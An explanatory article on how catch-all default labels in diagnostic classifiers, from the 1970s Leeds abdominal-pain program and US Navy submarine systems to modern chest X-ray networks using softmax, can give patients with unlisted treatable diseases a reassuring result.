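# How the default labels of narrow diagnostic classifiers hide treatable disease

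## What is a default label?

A diagnostic classifier is a computer program that takes information about a patient, such as an X-ray image or a set of symptoms, and returns one or more answers from a fixed list called the label set. Developers build most current classifiers by machine learning, in which a training procedure adjusts the program until its answers match those attached to thousands of past cases. A patient whose disease is missing from the label set still gets an answer from it, often a catch-all such as "no finding", "benign" or "non-specific pain". The default label is this catch-all, which the classifier returns when it detects nothing more specific.

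Suppose developers build a chest X-ray system to detect four diseases, its target conditions: pneumonia, pneumothorax (a collapsed lung), pleural effusion (fluid around the lung) and an enlarged heart. Its only other answer is "No finding". A woman comes to the emergency department with pain in her upper abdomen, and her X-ray shows a thin crescent of gas under the diaphragm. This is pneumoperitoneum, free gas in the abdomen. It usually means that the stomach or bowel has perforated and that she needs a surgeon the same day. Her lungs are clear and her heart is a normal size, so the system correctly rules out all four target conditions and prints "No finding".

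Pneumoperitoneum is an unlisted disease for this system, meaning a disease outside its label set. Two of the best-known public collections of chest X-rays also had no label for it until *Long-Tailed Classification of Thorax Diseases on Chest X-Ray* (2022) added labels for it and four other rare findings, drawn from the radiologists' written reports.

Real label sets have more than four labels, but they are still short. *ChestX-ray8* (Wang, Peng and colleagues, 2017), a database from the US National Institutes of Health, uses eight diseases. The main task of the *CXR-LT 2026 Challenge* (2026), a competition for chest X-ray classifiers, has 30 labels, one of which is "Normal". By comparison, *CXR-LT 2024* (Lin, Holste and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate of more than 4,500 distinct radiological findings. The missing diseases are mostly the rare ones, because of how the labels are chosen.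 *ChestX-ray8* uses diseases that radiologists see often, and *CXR-LT 2024* added a new finding only if it occurred often enough for a reliable evaluation. *MC-CXR* (2026), a test for models that take both images and text, leaves out one category of finding partly because it had too few examples. These choices are sensible, since nobody can train or test a program on a handful of cases.

### Four kinds of default label

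Developers can train the default as a class of its own, called a residual class. They label every image without a listed disease "No finding", and the training procedure treats these images as one more category with its own appearance. Most of them may show healthy chests, but some show unlisted diseases. In *CheXpert*, Irvin, Rajpurkar and colleagues (2019) trained models this way on radiographs from Stanford Hospital. Their software reads each radiologist's report and marks 14 observations. It marks "No Finding" as positive when it marks no listed pathology as positive or uncertain. The models then learn to give a probability for "No Finding" much as they do for pneumonia.

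Irvin and colleagues intended "No Finding" to capture the absence of all pathologies, but their rule cannot guarantee this. One sample report they print mentions some findings that their list covers, along with degenerative changes in the lumbar spine, for which the list has no label. If the spinal changes had been the only abnormality, the rule would have produced "No Finding". Lin and colleagues describe the same problem. When their competition's list grew from 14 labels to 26, an image that carried "No Finding" under the old list might show one of the 12 additions. They replaced the label with "Normal", which requires that the report contain no heart or lung disease or abnormality.

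Other systems have no such class. They run a separate yes-or-no test for each listed disease, and the default is the absence of any flagged finding. ChestX-ray8 labels each image with eight digits, and eight zeros mean "Normal", which Wang and colleagues define as no pathology within the eight listed categories. In that version, 84,312 of 108,948 images, or 77%, counted as normal. In a later version with 14 diseases, the number was 60,361, or 54%, according to a table in *Enhancing Network Initialization for Medical AI Models Using Large-Scale, Unlabeled Natural Images* (2023). The text-mining method also changed between versions, so the longer list may not explain the whole drop. The table labels this row "No finding (healthy)", although a patient with no finding is not necessarily healthy.

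A default can also come from a fallback rule. The system computes a probability for each target condition, and the software prints "No finding" when none reaches a threshold set by the developers, say 50%. Suppose one patient's probabilities are 38% for effusion, 31% for pneumonia, 22% for an enlarged heart and 12% for pneumothorax, while another patient's are all below 2%. Both patients get the label "No finding", even though the first result is uncertain. The CheXpert rule for written reports is more careful because it withholds "No Finding" if even one pathology is uncertain.

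Finally, the default may be a genuine diagnosis. Some label sets include a harmless condition so common and varied that unfamiliar cases tend to be given that label. "Non-specific abdominal pain" was such a label in the first computer diagnosis programs. In the chest X-ray example, "old scarring" might have become the default if the developers had added it as a fifth finding.

Humpherys and Jones (2026), in *Accuracy Is Not Risk*, use a hypothetical case to show how much risk a benign label can hide. A program assesses a patient with chest discomfort and gives acid reflux a probability of 52% and muscular pain 18%. It splits the remaining 30% among a blocked coronary artery, a clot in the lung and a tear in the aorta. If it reports only its top answer, the label is "reflux". With the event rates they assume for each cause, the patient's chance of death or cardiac arrest within 30 days is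 5.57%, against 0.1% for someone who actually has reflux. They propose reporting the probabilities, or the risk calculated from them, along with the label. That helps when the dangerous disease is on the program's list. Their example assumes that the five causes cover every possibility, and if a patient had a sixth, the full set of probabilities would not show it either.

### Three populations

Whether to trust a default label also depends on which patients the figures describe. The training population is the group of patients whose records or images the developers used to build the classifier. For CheXpert, that is 65,240 people who had chest X-rays at Stanford between 2002 and 2017.

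The intended-use population is the patients for whom the developer says the system may be used. Regulators concentrate on this group. In April 2026, the International Medical Device Regulators Forum (IMDRF), which writes common documents for national authorities, published a draft *Technical Framework for Artificial Intelligence Life Cycle Management* (2026). The draft, which is neither regulation nor guidance, lists information that a device's labelling may need, including the populations and conditions for which the device can be used and its known limitations. An earlier principle from IMDRF (2025) is that clinical evaluation should include data representative of the intended patients.

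The patients who arrive may also differ from those the system was designed for. Suppose the developers of the four-finding system trained it on adults at one university hospital, and the instructions limit it to adults with a cough or breathlessness. On a busy night, the emergency department may run every chest film through it, including those of a two-year-old and the woman with abdominal pain. Neither patient belongs to the intended-use population, and the software has no step that checks whether a patient does.

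The most likely label can depend on the population, even for an ordinary image. Humpherys and Jones imagine a breast-imaging model from a setting where "probably benign" cases outnumber suspicious ones by 90 to 10. The model gives one image a 70% probability of being "probably benign". If a clinic with a ratio of 60 to 40 uses the same model, the correct probability for that image is 28%, and "suspicious" becomes the more likely label.

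### Three ways for a case to be unfamiliar

An out-of-distribution case is unlike those in the training data. Its disease may be missing from the classifier's labels, like the gas under the diaphragm. Researchers can also create such cases on purpose. In *A Benchmark of Medical Out of Distribution Detection*, Cao, Huang and colleagues (2020) trained a chest X-ray classifier on 10 of 14 conditions and held out the other four, including pneumothorax, as unseen diseases.

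The disease may also be on the list but take an unusual form. In *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging*, Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues (2019) examined a classifier for 14 chest conditions, including pneumothorax, or collapsed lung. Doctors treat a collapsed lung by inserting a chest drain, and 80% of the pneumothorax images in the test set already showed one, so the untreated form was the less familiar one for this classifier. The researchers scored the classifier by how well it ranked images with the disease above images without it, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Its overall score of 0.87 hid the gap between 0.94 on collapsed lungs with a drain and 0.77 on those without.

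The patient or the equipment may also differ from those in the training data. Castro, Walker and Glocker (2020), in *Causality matters in medical imaging*, describe a prostate cancer model trained on high-resolution scans of mostly younger men, which clinics then apply to scans from ordinary machines and to men of other ages. *OpenMIBOOD* (2025), a set of tests for detecting unfamiliar medical images, separates this problem from that of a new disease. One of its brain-scan test sets contains images from a scanner model withheld from training, and another shows stroke damage, where the training data had only healthy and Alzheimer's brains.

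In practice, the three often occur together. *PediCXR* (2022), a collection of chest X-rays from children with a median age of under two, has its own list of findings, including the "boot-shaped heart", a sign of a congenital defect that surgeons can repair. It appears in 35 of 7,728 training images. A child with this sign is an unfamiliar kind of patient for a system built on adults, and probably also has a disease the system doesn't list. *Safeguarding AI in Medical Imaging* (2025) includes 60 brain scans from sub-Saharan Africa, which differ in patients, equipment and the form of the disease. They tend to be of lower quality and, because diagnosis there came late, to show more advanced disease.

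### Sensitivity, specificity and negative predictive value

Almost every study of diagnostic classifiers uses the same three measures. The counts below are invented and describe 1,000 patients of the four-finding system, each with at most one disease.

| Result | Target condition | Unlisted disease | Neither | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finding flagged | 90 | 2 | 43 | 135 |
| "No finding" | 10 | 18 | 837 | 865 |
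| Total | 100 | 20 | 880 | 1,000 |

Sensitivity, usually called recall in machine-learning papers, is the share of patients with a target condition whom the system flags. Here that is 90 of 100, or 90%. Specificity is the share of patients without a target condition whom the system does not flag. Here that is 855 (18 plus 837) of 900, or 95%. Negative predictive value is the share of patients with a negative result who do not have the target condition. Here that is 855 of 865, or 98.8%.

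The 18 patients with an unlisted disease and a "No finding" result count as successes in the last two figures. A reader who saw only the negative predictive value would conclude that about one in 87 patients with a default label is ill. The table shows 28 ill patients with that label, or about one in 31. Better training on the four target conditions would not help the 18. Even if the system caught all 100 target cases without any new false alarms, which would raise its negative predictive value to 100%, these patients would still receive a "No finding" result.

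Negative predictive value also changes with the population. If 300 of the 1,000 patients had a target condition and the system kept the same sensitivity and specificity, the negative predictive value would fall from 98.8% to 95.7%. A value from the intended-use population is therefore a poor estimate for a hospital with sicker patients.

### Why the failure is silent, and why treatability matters

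The system gives the same output for the woman with the perforated bowel and a healthy man in the next cubicle. It shows no error or warning, so a clinician would need information from elsewhere to tell them apart. A refusal to answer, known as abstention, would at least look different from a healthy result. IMDRF's draft lists out-of-distribution inputs among the risks that manufacturers should manage, along with automation bias, the tendency of users to rely on an automated system over their own knowledge. These two risks are more dangerous together here, because a busy doctor who gets a reassuring answer may stop looking.

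The harm from a wrong default label depends on how much treatment could have helped in the meantime. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues also found that a classifier for limb X-rays scored 0.76 on degenerative joint disease, against 0.91 overall. They judged this unlikely to matter clinically, because the disease is rarely an important or unexpected finding and is unlikely to cause rapid complications. They worried far more about collapsed lungs without a drain, because an untreated pneumothorax can kill and a treated one is usually harmless. A wrong "No finding" deprives the patient of an explanation and of time to plan even when the disease has no treatment. If the disease is treatable, the delay can also prevent a recovery that was possible on the day of the scan.

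Doctors use catch-all diagnoses too, and need them. "Non-specific chest pain" should be a diagnosis of exclusion, which the doctor reaches after considering the dangerous causes and testing for those that remain plausible. The doctor should also tell the patient which symptoms to come back for. Doctors do not always do all this, especially at the end of a long shift, but they are not limited to a fixed list of causes, and a patient's story can suggest new ones. The four-finding system's "No finding" label excludes at most four diseases, which do not include a perforated bowel.

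## What did the first computer diagnosis programs do with diseases they did not know?

In 1971 the surgeon F. T. de Dombal and a team at the University of Leeds tested a computer program on patients who came into hospital with sudden abdominal pain. It was one of the earliest diagnosis programs to run on real emergencies. A doctor filled in a form with the patient's symptoms and examination findings, and the computer printed a probability for each of seven diagnoses. Six were diseases: appendicitis, cholecystitis (an inflamed gallbladder), a blocked small bowel, pancreatitis, a perforated ulcer and diverticular disease (inflamed pouches in the bowel wall). The seventh was the default label, "non-specific abdominal pain", and the program had no separate answer for any other disease.

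### How the Leeds program reached an answer

The program used the records of past patients and Bayes' theorem, a rule for revising a probability given new evidence. For each of the seven diagnoses, it multiplied the share of past patients who had that diagnosis by the fraction of those patients who had each of the new patient's findings. It then scaled the seven results so that they added up to 100%. The table shows a simplified case with invented numbers, two findings, and the five rarer diseases grouped together.

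| Step | Appendicitis | Non-specific pain | Five other diseases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of past patients | 30% | 50% | 20% |
| Of these, share with pain at the lower right | 70% | 20% | 5% |
| Of these, share with pain when the doctor's hand lets go | 80% | 20% | 20% |
| Product | 0.168 | 0.020 | 0.002 |
| Product divided by the total, 0.19 | 88% | 11% | 1% |

The last step hides an unlisted disease. Suppose a woman has a bleeding ovarian cyst, and her findings are unusual for every diagnosis on the list. Her products might be 0.0024 for non-specific pain, 0.0006 for appendicitis and almost zero for the rest. The program divides them by their total, 0.003, and prints "non-specific pain 80%, appendicitis 20%". The first patient's findings fitted the list about 60 times better than hers did, but the division removes that difference, so her printout gives no sign of the poor fit.

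### The 1971 trial

The trial ran for 11 months at the General Infirmary in Leeds and covered 304 patients. The researchers entered into the program the findings that a registrar (a mid-level surgeon) recorded on first seeing the patient. They kept the program's answer from the surgeons in charge and later compared it with the final diagnosis. The final diagnosis was non-specific pain in 149 patients, or 49%. Another 85 had appendicitis, 62 had one of the other five diseases, and eight had something not on the list.

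The program's most probable diagnosis was right in 279 of the 304 patients, an accuracy of 91.8%. The team also reported an accuracy of 94.9% among 294 patients, leaving out ten whom the program could not have diagnosed correctly. For two of the ten, the program gave no answer because their doctors could not agree on the findings. The other eight had diseases that were not on the program's list. All eight needed urgent surgery, for conditions such as a bleeding ovarian cyst, a perforated bowel cancer and a ruptured collection of blood around the spleen. The team called the higher figure unrealistic, because no hospital can be sure that its patients will have only the diseases on a list.

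The most senior doctor to see each patient was right in 79.6% of cases, well below either figure for the program. These doctors correctly named only one of the eight unlisted diseases, but they could answer "unknown" or "other", and did so for two of the eight.

Unlisted diseases made up less than 3% of cases, which the team took as a sign that seven headings were nearly enough. But these cases came from a surgical ward, and doctors in the receiving room had already sent many other patients home. The trial also left out one patient whose diagnosis remained in doubt even after an operation.

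The team was especially pleased with the default label, "non-specific abdominal pain", which was right 136 times out of 137. This would mean much less if the count left out the eight unlisted emergencies, but the program's other errors suggest that it included them. Among patients with a specific listed disease, the program mislabelled one with appendicitis, one with a blocked bowel and two with pancreatitis. The last three seem to have received the names of other specific diseases. The patient with appendicitis probably did not get the default label either, because the team wrote that following the program would not have delayed surgery in any case of appendicitis. So the one wrong default label probably went to one of the eight, and the other seven probably got the name of some listed disease. If the count did leave out the eight, and all of them had received the default label, the true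 figure would be 136 of 145, or 94%.

On the likelier reading, the program usually gave an unlisted emergency on this ward a wrong diagnosis rather than false reassurance. That error is less dangerous, because surgeons will at least be watching a woman whose bleeding cyst is labelled "appendicitis". For appendicitis, the program's default label was safer than the doctors'. Senior doctors first labelled six of the 85 appendicitis patients "non-specific", and those six waited more than eight hours for a decision to operate.

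The 136 correct default labels did not necessarily mean that the patients had no treatable disease. The team used "non-specific" when it found no cause and the patient got better, or when surgeons opened the abdomen and found nothing. It also included a few patients with known illnesses that did not need surgery, such as urinary tract infection. If the program called such an infection "non-specific abdominal pain", that counted as correct. The label was good enough for a surgeon deciding whether to operate, but it did not show that the patient needed antibiotics. Some patients with this diagnosis also turn out to have a serious disease that nobody found at the time.

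### A version for submarines

The US Navy wanted the program for nuclear submarines, where a corpsman, a sailor with medical training, usually provided the only care. He had no X-ray machine and often could not contact a doctor on shore. Evacuating a patient by helicopter was dangerous and could end the mission. Ryack, Henderson and colleagues tested an adapted version in the emergency room of a naval hospital in San Diego (*An Evaluation of a Computer Based Medical Diagnostic/Information System for Nuclear Submarines*, 1979).

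The new label set had eight entries. It added renal colic (the pain of a kidney stone) and dyspepsia, and it dropped pancreatitis, a disease found in eight of the Leeds patients. A sailor with pancreatitis therefore had a disease that was not on the list. The default class changed to cover diseases that the Navy did not consider grounds for evacuation, including urinary infections, gastroenteritis and swollen lymph nodes in the abdomen.

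Corpsmen near the end of their training collected the data after about eight hours of instruction in the system. To score the program, the researchers accepted a diagnosis only if its probability was above 50%, and otherwise recorded "non-specific abdominal pain". If the program gave a patient a 48% chance of appendicitis and a 40% chance of a blocked bowel, they would have recorded non-specific pain.

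The San Diego researchers collected 186 cases and excluded 53 (28%). Some had no confirmed diagnosis or lacked data. Others had a final diagnosis that was "inappropriate for the evaluation", which presumably means it was not on the list. The report does not give the number of these cases. The Leeds team had counted such patients as failures instead of excluding them.

Even so, the program was right in only 61.6% of the remaining 133 cases, against 73.7% for the emergency room physicians. If the program's answers had decided who left the submarine, 5.3% of patients (about seven) would have stayed aboard when they needed evacuation, against 0.6% (about one) on the physicians' diagnoses. Ryack and colleagues suggested that the corpsmen's inexperience had affected the data. They also pointed out that the program's records came from Leeds patients of all ages, most of whom a doctor had already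 referred to hospital, while the San Diego patients were between 14 and 60 and had not yet seen a doctor.

The final diagnosis was partly a guess. If the hospital had not admitted a patient and no test had established a diagnosis, the researchers waited 12 weeks. They recorded non-specific abdominal pain if the patient did not return to the naval hospital in that time. Someone who went to a civilian surgeon the next day would have counted as a success for the default label. This form of verification bias makes default labels look more accurate than they are.

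### What the default label concealed at sea

The Navy then put the program on submarines. *Computer-Assisted Diagnosis Program for Acute Abdominal Pain* (Osborne, 1983) described the first 15 months, which produced 26 fully documented cases. By then the program had only six labels. It gave 15 of the patients the default label, non-specific pain, and was wrong about two of them. One had a bleeding ulcer and the other had ulcerative colitis, a chronic inflammation of the large bowel. Neither disease was among the program's labels, and for both patients it had put the probability of non-specific pain at 95% or more.

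The man with the ulcer was vomiting blood. The corpsman agreed with the program's finding that the man's abdomen seemed harmless, but he recognised the blood as serious and recommended evacuation. The patient recovered ashore after a transfusion of several units. Osborne counted this case as an error by the program and described its answers in all the others, including that of the man with colitis, as "correct or reasonable". The answer for the man with colitis was reasonable by the Navy's definition because he did not need to leave the submarine, but he had a treatable disease that the label did not identify.

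A sample of 15, with two errors, is too small to estimate an error rate. The corpsmen also did not report 80–90% of their abdominal pain cases, mostly because of the paperwork and worries about how the Navy would use the data.

Southerland and Fisherkeller (1987) explain in *ABDX*, a later manual for corpsmen, that the program considers only 37 questions about the patient, so heavy vomiting of blood or a stab wound to the abdomen would not affect its answer. They warn that the patient may have an illness other than the six on the list, and that the default class stands for only some of the diseases missing from the program, those that neither need surgery nor threaten life.

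The program could not apply that distinction. It compared each patient with six groups of past patients, so someone with a seventh disease got the label of whichever group he resembled most. The manual does give the corpsman some help with diseases the default label might cover. Its treatment guide for non-specific pain includes instructions for treating peptic ulcer disease with hourly antacids for two weeks and a lower dose for the next two months. It also warns that 10–20% of ulcers with symptoms go on to bleed or perforate.

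*MEDIC* (Caras, Southerland and Fisherkeller, 1989), the manual for the next version, tells corpsmen more bluntly that the computer cannot say it "doesn't know" and will always make a diagnosis once it has a minimum number of answers.

This version also covered women and added five diagnoses for them: pelvic infection, urinary infection, ovarian cyst, incomplete abortion and ectopic pregnancy, in which the embryo grows outside the womb and can cause fatal bleeding. Its designers put these on a second list instead of extending the first. Both lists contained appendicitis and non-specific pain, and the corpsman could switch between them without re-entering anything.

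When the gynecological list shows one of its diseases as highly probable, it gives non-specific pain a low probability. Caras and colleagues report that for the same patient on the general list, which lacks that disease, the probability of non-specific pain "jumps up to near" the figure that the disease had. A woman with a probable ectopic pregnancy on the gynecological list would therefore be shown as probably having non-specific pain.

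This is the clearest demonstration from this period of how a default label hides disease, because the patient and her findings stay the same and only the list changes. It was not an experiment, though, and the manual gives no case counts. The manual's remedy is for the corpsman to check the gynecological list whenever the general one shows a high probability of non-specific pain, but there was no second list to check for a man with an unlisted disease.

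### Why always answering "non-specific" scored so well

Ryack and colleagues ran a second experiment, at a naval clinic in Little Creek, Virginia, to see how corpsmen did without the computer. They dropped 33 of the 75 cases, and the corpsmen were right in 83.3% of the remaining 42. That looks far better than the program's 61.6% in San Diego, and better than the physicians' accuracy there.

The corpsmen scored higher overall because of the mix of patients. The published percentages imply that 35 of the 42 had non-specific pain and seven had a specific disease. The corpsmen were right about 33 of the 35 but only two of the seven. They would have scored the same 83.3% by writing "non-specific" on every form without looking at anyone. Ryack and colleagues noticed this and suspected that the corpsmen were partly relying on how common non-specific pain was. The program did better on specific diseases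 in San Diego, with 61.3% correct against the corpsmen's 28.6%. It therefore found a larger share of the patients who needed treatment, despite its lower overall score.

The Navy met the same problem with a program for chest pain, which had four labels: heart attack, angina, chest infection and "non-specific chest pain". Fisherkeller, Southerland and Moeller explain in the user's manual, *CPDX*, that the designers had meant to give collapsed lung its own label but found too few cases and put it under "chest infection". At best, a corpsman whose patient had a collapsed lung would see the name of a disease with a completely different treatment.

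Luria, Southerland and Stetson (1990), in *A Clinical Trial of a Computer Diagnosis Program for Chest Pain*, tested the program on 132 patients at three naval hospitals. The program was right in 72% of cases, and the emergency room physicians were right in 79%. Answering "non-specific" every time would have been right in 82%, because 108 of the patients had non-specific pain.

| Trial | Patients | Always "non-specific" | Program | Clinicians |
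|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leeds, abdominal pain | 304 | 49% | 92% | 80% |
| San Diego, abdominal pain | 133 | 53% | 62% | 74% |
| Little Creek, abdominal pain | 42 | 83% | not used | 83% |
| Three naval hospitals, chest pain | 132 | 82% | 72% | 79% |

The Leeds program stands out because it beat the trivial strategy by a wide margin. In the chest pain trial, accuracy is almost no help in judging whether the program was useful, and the patients given the default label are more informative. The program gave that label to 101 people, 12 of whom had one of its target conditions: one heart attack, five cases of angina and six chest infections. The physicians gave it to 88 people, two of whom had a target condition, one a heart attack and the other an infection.

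The physicians had heart tracings, X-rays and blood tests, which the program did not use because submarines lacked them. Luria and colleagues also argued that the corpsman mainly needs to know whether the patient may be having a heart attack. On that question the program did as well as the physicians, since it labelled eight of the nine heart attacks as heart attack or angina. Luria and colleagues concluded that the program was suitable for isolated places, to aid medical staff but not to replace them.

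### Other hospitals, with opposite results

Meanwhile, the original program had spread through British hospitals. *Computer aided diagnosis of acute abdominal pain* (Adams, Chan and colleagues, 1986) covered 16,737 patients at eight centres and compared patients seen before the program arrived with patients seen after it. De Dombal was one of the researchers. The diagnostic accuracy of the first doctor to see each patient rose from 45.6% to 65.3%. Among patients with appendicitis, the share whose appendix had burst before surgery fell from 23.7% to 11.5%. Deaths fell from 1.20% to 0.92%, but there were too few to rule out chance.

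The fall in burst appendixes is hard to dismiss because it does not depend on how anyone defines non-specific pain. It is less clear how much of the improvement came from the computer. At four of the centres, the researchers gave some doctors only the structured form for recording symptoms, and their accuracy rose from 45.7% to 56.7%. Doctors who had both the form and the computer reached 64.8%. So more than half of the gain appeared with the paper form alone, which has no set of labels and can't assign a default one.

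Some of the remaining improvement may reflect the scoring. Before the program arrived, the first doctor made no diagnosis in 14% of cases, and Adams and colleagues counted these as errors. Afterwards, this fell to 2%. At the three large centres where patients came in through the emergency department, about 64% had a final diagnosis of non-specific pain. A doctor who used to leave the line blank could therefore raise his score by writing "non-specific abdominal pain", even if he understood the case no better. This cannot be the whole explanation, because firm but wrong diagnoses also became less common.

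At the same three centres, doctors admitted 26% of patients with non-specific pain in the later period, down from 41%. If the label was right, this spared patients unnecessary admissions. But the researchers followed each patient only until discharge or death, so a disease that became apparent a week after the patient went home would not have counted as a labelling error. They also did not report what the program did with unlisted diseases.

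The results were very different in three Scottish hospitals, where Sutton (1989), in *How Accurate is Computer-Aided Diagnosis?*, tested the program on 6,962 cases. The program was right in 48–59% of cases, an amended version in 56–62%, and the hospitals' own clinicians in 65%. Sutton concluded that programs of this kind had "no useful role" in diagnosing acute abdominal pain.

The two studies' results conflict less than their conclusions do. Adams and colleagues measured doctors before and after they had help. Those doctors were mostly juniors, and they were right 46% of the time at the start. Sutton compared the program with clinicians who were already right 65% of the time, about where the English doctors finished. A program that is right 60% of the time might help the first group and mislead the second. But the program's accuracy also differed between the studies. It was 68.2% in the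 eight-centre study, even without the cases that doctors thought too obvious to enter, and never reached 60% in Scotland. It had been 92% in the original trial and 62% in San Diego, so this was another sign that its accuracy depended heavily on where it was used.

*Systematic reviews of clinical decision tools for acute abdominal pain* (2006) found such tools potentially useful for confirming appendicitis "but not in ruling it out". It also found structured checklists promising, on paper or on a computer, which agrees with the forms' results in 1986.

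### MYCIN and the doctor's common sense

Other early programs used rules from experts instead of records of past patients. The best known was MYCIN, which advised doctors on antibiotics for meningitis and blood infections. It did as well as specialists within that field. In *Some Expert Systems Need Common Sense* (1984), the computer scientist John McCarthy used MYCIN to show how such a program fails just outside its field.

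MYCIN handled one kind of unfamiliar case better than the Leeds program. If the doctor typed the name of a bacterium that MYCIN had no entry for, it returned "unrecognized response", a crude form of abstention. This happened with the bacterium that causes Legionnaires' disease, which scientists understood only after MYCIN was finished.

MYCIN could also fail with a bacterium it did recognise, such as the one that causes cholera. For a patient with cholera bacteria in his intestines, it would recommend two weeks of the antibiotic tetracycline and nothing else. McCarthy wrote that the drug would presumably kill the bacteria, but that the patient would most likely die of cholera long before then. Cholera kills through the loss of fluid in diarrhoea, and MYCIN had rules about bacteria and drugs but no representation of illness or death.

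McCarthy did not think this made MYCIN useless. He wrote that the physician "will presumably know that the diarrhea has to be treated" and will look elsewhere for the treatment. Some experts he consulted were less comfortable with this assumption and thought MYCIN fit only for experiments, because it had no information about its own limitations.

The corpsman who evacuated the man vomiting blood had the kind of knowledge McCarthy was counting on, and an obvious symptom to prompt him. In the cholera example, the doctor has even more to go on, because he already knows the diagnosis and only the treatment is incomplete. A doctor who reads "non-specific abdominal pain" has no disease to look up and, unless the patient shows a sign as plain as blood, no obvious symptom to prompt him.

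## Why does a classifier give an unfamiliar disease a familiar name?

The Leeds program always produced a diagnosis because its last step divided the seven products by their total. Most image classifiers today are neural networks, which pass an image through many layers of simple calculations. The settings of these calculations, called weights, come from training. Neural networks have little in common with the Leeds program, but those that choose one label from a list usually end with the same kind of division.

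### A probability that assumes the list is complete

Suppose a chest X-ray classifier gives a patient a 90% probability of pneumonia. A doctor would naturally read this as the chance that the patient has pneumonia. But the classifier's probabilities cover only its own labels and must add up to 100%, so the figure is the chance of pneumonia if the patient's condition is on the list. Enevoldsen, Gundersen and colleagues (2023), in *Familiarity-Based Open-Set Recognition Under Adversarial Attacks*, write this condition into their definition of what such a classifier estimates. The doctor's question needs a second factor (the vertical bar means "given"):

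P(pneumonia | image) = P(pneumonia | image, condition is on the list) × P(condition is on the list | image)

If there is only a 40% chance that the condition is on the classifier's list, the chance of pneumonia is 0.9 × 0.4, or 36%. The other listed conditions share 4%, and the remaining 60% belongs to unlisted diseases. The classifier still outputs 90% because it doesn't calculate the chance that the condition is on its list.

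*Generalized ODIN* (Hsu, Shen and colleagues, 2020) uses the same rule to explain why networks are often overconfident about unfamiliar images. In its example, an image has a 10% chance of being the kind the network was built for, and a 9% chance of both being that kind and deserving the top label. The network gives the label a confidence of 90%, which is 9% divided by 10%.

Developers cannot easily add the missing factor. A classifier trained only on listed diseases has no examples of unlisted ones to learn from, and Hsu and colleagues write that there is no principled way to learn the factor without further assumptions. Even with the correct value, the classifier would become less confident but rank the listed diseases in the same order, so pneumonia would still come first, at 36%. *Towards neural networks that provably know when they don't know* (2019) includes a correction of this kind.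 Such a correction helps only if the software can report the 60% probability that the disease is unlisted or decline to answer.

### What softmax leaves out

The division usually takes a form called softmax. The network's last layer gives each label a score, which can be any positive or negative number. Softmax raises the constant *e* (about 2.718) to the power of each score, then divides each result by the total:

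P(label *k*) = exp(*s*ₖ) / [exp(*s*₁) + exp(*s*₂) + … + exp(*s*ₙ)]

Here *s*ₖ is the score of label *k*, and exp means "*e* to the power of". The table applies the formula to two invented patients, using a classifier whose three labels are pneumonia, pleural effusion and "No finding".

| Step | First patient | Second patient |
|---|---|---|
| Scores | 1, −1, −1 | 6, 4, 4 |
| *e* to the power of each score | 2.72, 0.37, 0.37 | 403, 55, 55 |
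| Total | 3.45 | 513 |
| Probability of pneumonia | 79% | 79% |

Both printouts read "pneumonia 79%", even though the second patient's total is about 148 times the first's. Softmax depends only on the gaps between the scores, and the top score leads the others by 2 for both patients. If the first patient's scores are low because the image looks little like anything in the training data, the percentage does not show it.

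Researchers can calculate the total from the scores before the division. They often express it as an "energy", which in its simplest form is the negative logarithm of the softmax total (*Leveraging Intermediate Representations for Better Out-of-Distribution Detection*, 2025), so a higher energy means a smaller total and a less familiar image. *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection* (2020) compares a familiar image with one from an unrelated collection of house numbers. The network's top probabilities were 1.0 and 0.99, too close to tell the two apart. The energies were −11.19 and −7.11, so the familiar image's total was about 59 times larger.

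The total is a less trustworthy measure in a neural network than in the Leeds program, where it showed directly how well the patient's findings fitted the list. Dietterich and Guyer (2022) point out in *The Familiarity Hypothesis* that adding the same amount to every score does not change the error that training tries to reduce. Training therefore does not force the total to be small for unfamiliar images, although researchers have observed that it is often smaller than for familiar ones.

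A simple probability cut-off may miss an unlisted disease, because a classifier can still give one of its labels a high probability. In *Towards Open Set Deep Networks*, Bendale and Boult (2015) found that only a small fraction of unknown images received a low probability for every label. In one example, a network that had no label for rocks classified a picture of them as a baseball. Hsu and colleagues cite a classifier of handwritten digits that gave random noise a 91% probability of being a particular digit.

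### How separate detectors arrive at "No finding"

Some systems run a separate yes-or-no test, or detector, for each finding, since a patient can have several at once. Each detector converts its own score *s* into a probability with the formula 1 / (1 + exp(−*s*)), so a score of −3 becomes about 5%. A high score for one disease therefore does not lower the probability of another.

Suppose the woman with free gas under her diaphragm scores −3 on all four detectors in the four-finding system. Each disease has a probability of about 5%, none reaches the threshold, and the software prints "No finding". Softmax would have given each disease 25%. Unlike softmax, separate detectors preserve the strength of the evidence, so if every score rose by 5, every probability would rise to 88%. But a healthy patient also scores low on every detector, so his result and the woman's look the same. The San Diego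 researchers' 50% cut-off similarly led to uncertain abdominal cases being labelled "non-specific pain".

In *CheXseen*, Shi, Malhi and colleagues (2021) tested what happens to unlisted diseases in a system of this type, using the Stanford X-rays from CheXpert. They trained a model on "No Disease" and three findings: pleural effusion, an enlarged heart and consolidation (lung tissue filled with fluid or other material). They removed every training image that showed any of six other conditions, including collapsed lungs and fractures. They then scored how well the model's rankings separated diseased patients from healthy ones. On patients who had only the six missing conditions, it scored 0.937, compared with 0.957 for a model trained on all the diseases.

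Shi and colleagues concluded that models tend to falsely classify unseen diseases as "no disease". Their figures are better evidence for the direction of this error than for its size. The drop is small, and a ranking score does not show how many patients would get a false "No Disease" label at the threshold a hospital might use.

The drop disappeared in another of their models, which was trained on images of the six conditions without their labels. Presumably this model could still learn that these images did not belong under "No Disease". CheXpert's own labelling rule gives less protection to a disease outside its 14 observations, because it labels patients with only that disease "No Finding" in the training data.

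### Common labels and broad labels

The frequency of each label in the training data also affects which label an unfamiliar case gets. Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023), in *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, studied networks on eight datasets of images and text. As the inputs became less like the training data, the networks' predictions often moved towards the same set of probabilities, close to the best guess a network could make without looking at the input. For a classifier, that guess gives each label a probability equal to its frequency in the training data.

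Researchers have traced this to how a network computes its scores, partly from the input and partly from constants fixed in training. As an unfamiliar input passes through the layers, its signal tends to shrink, until the constants determine most of the score. In networks trained on handwritten digits and everyday photographs, the constants alone produced scores that nearly matched how often each label appeared in the training data.

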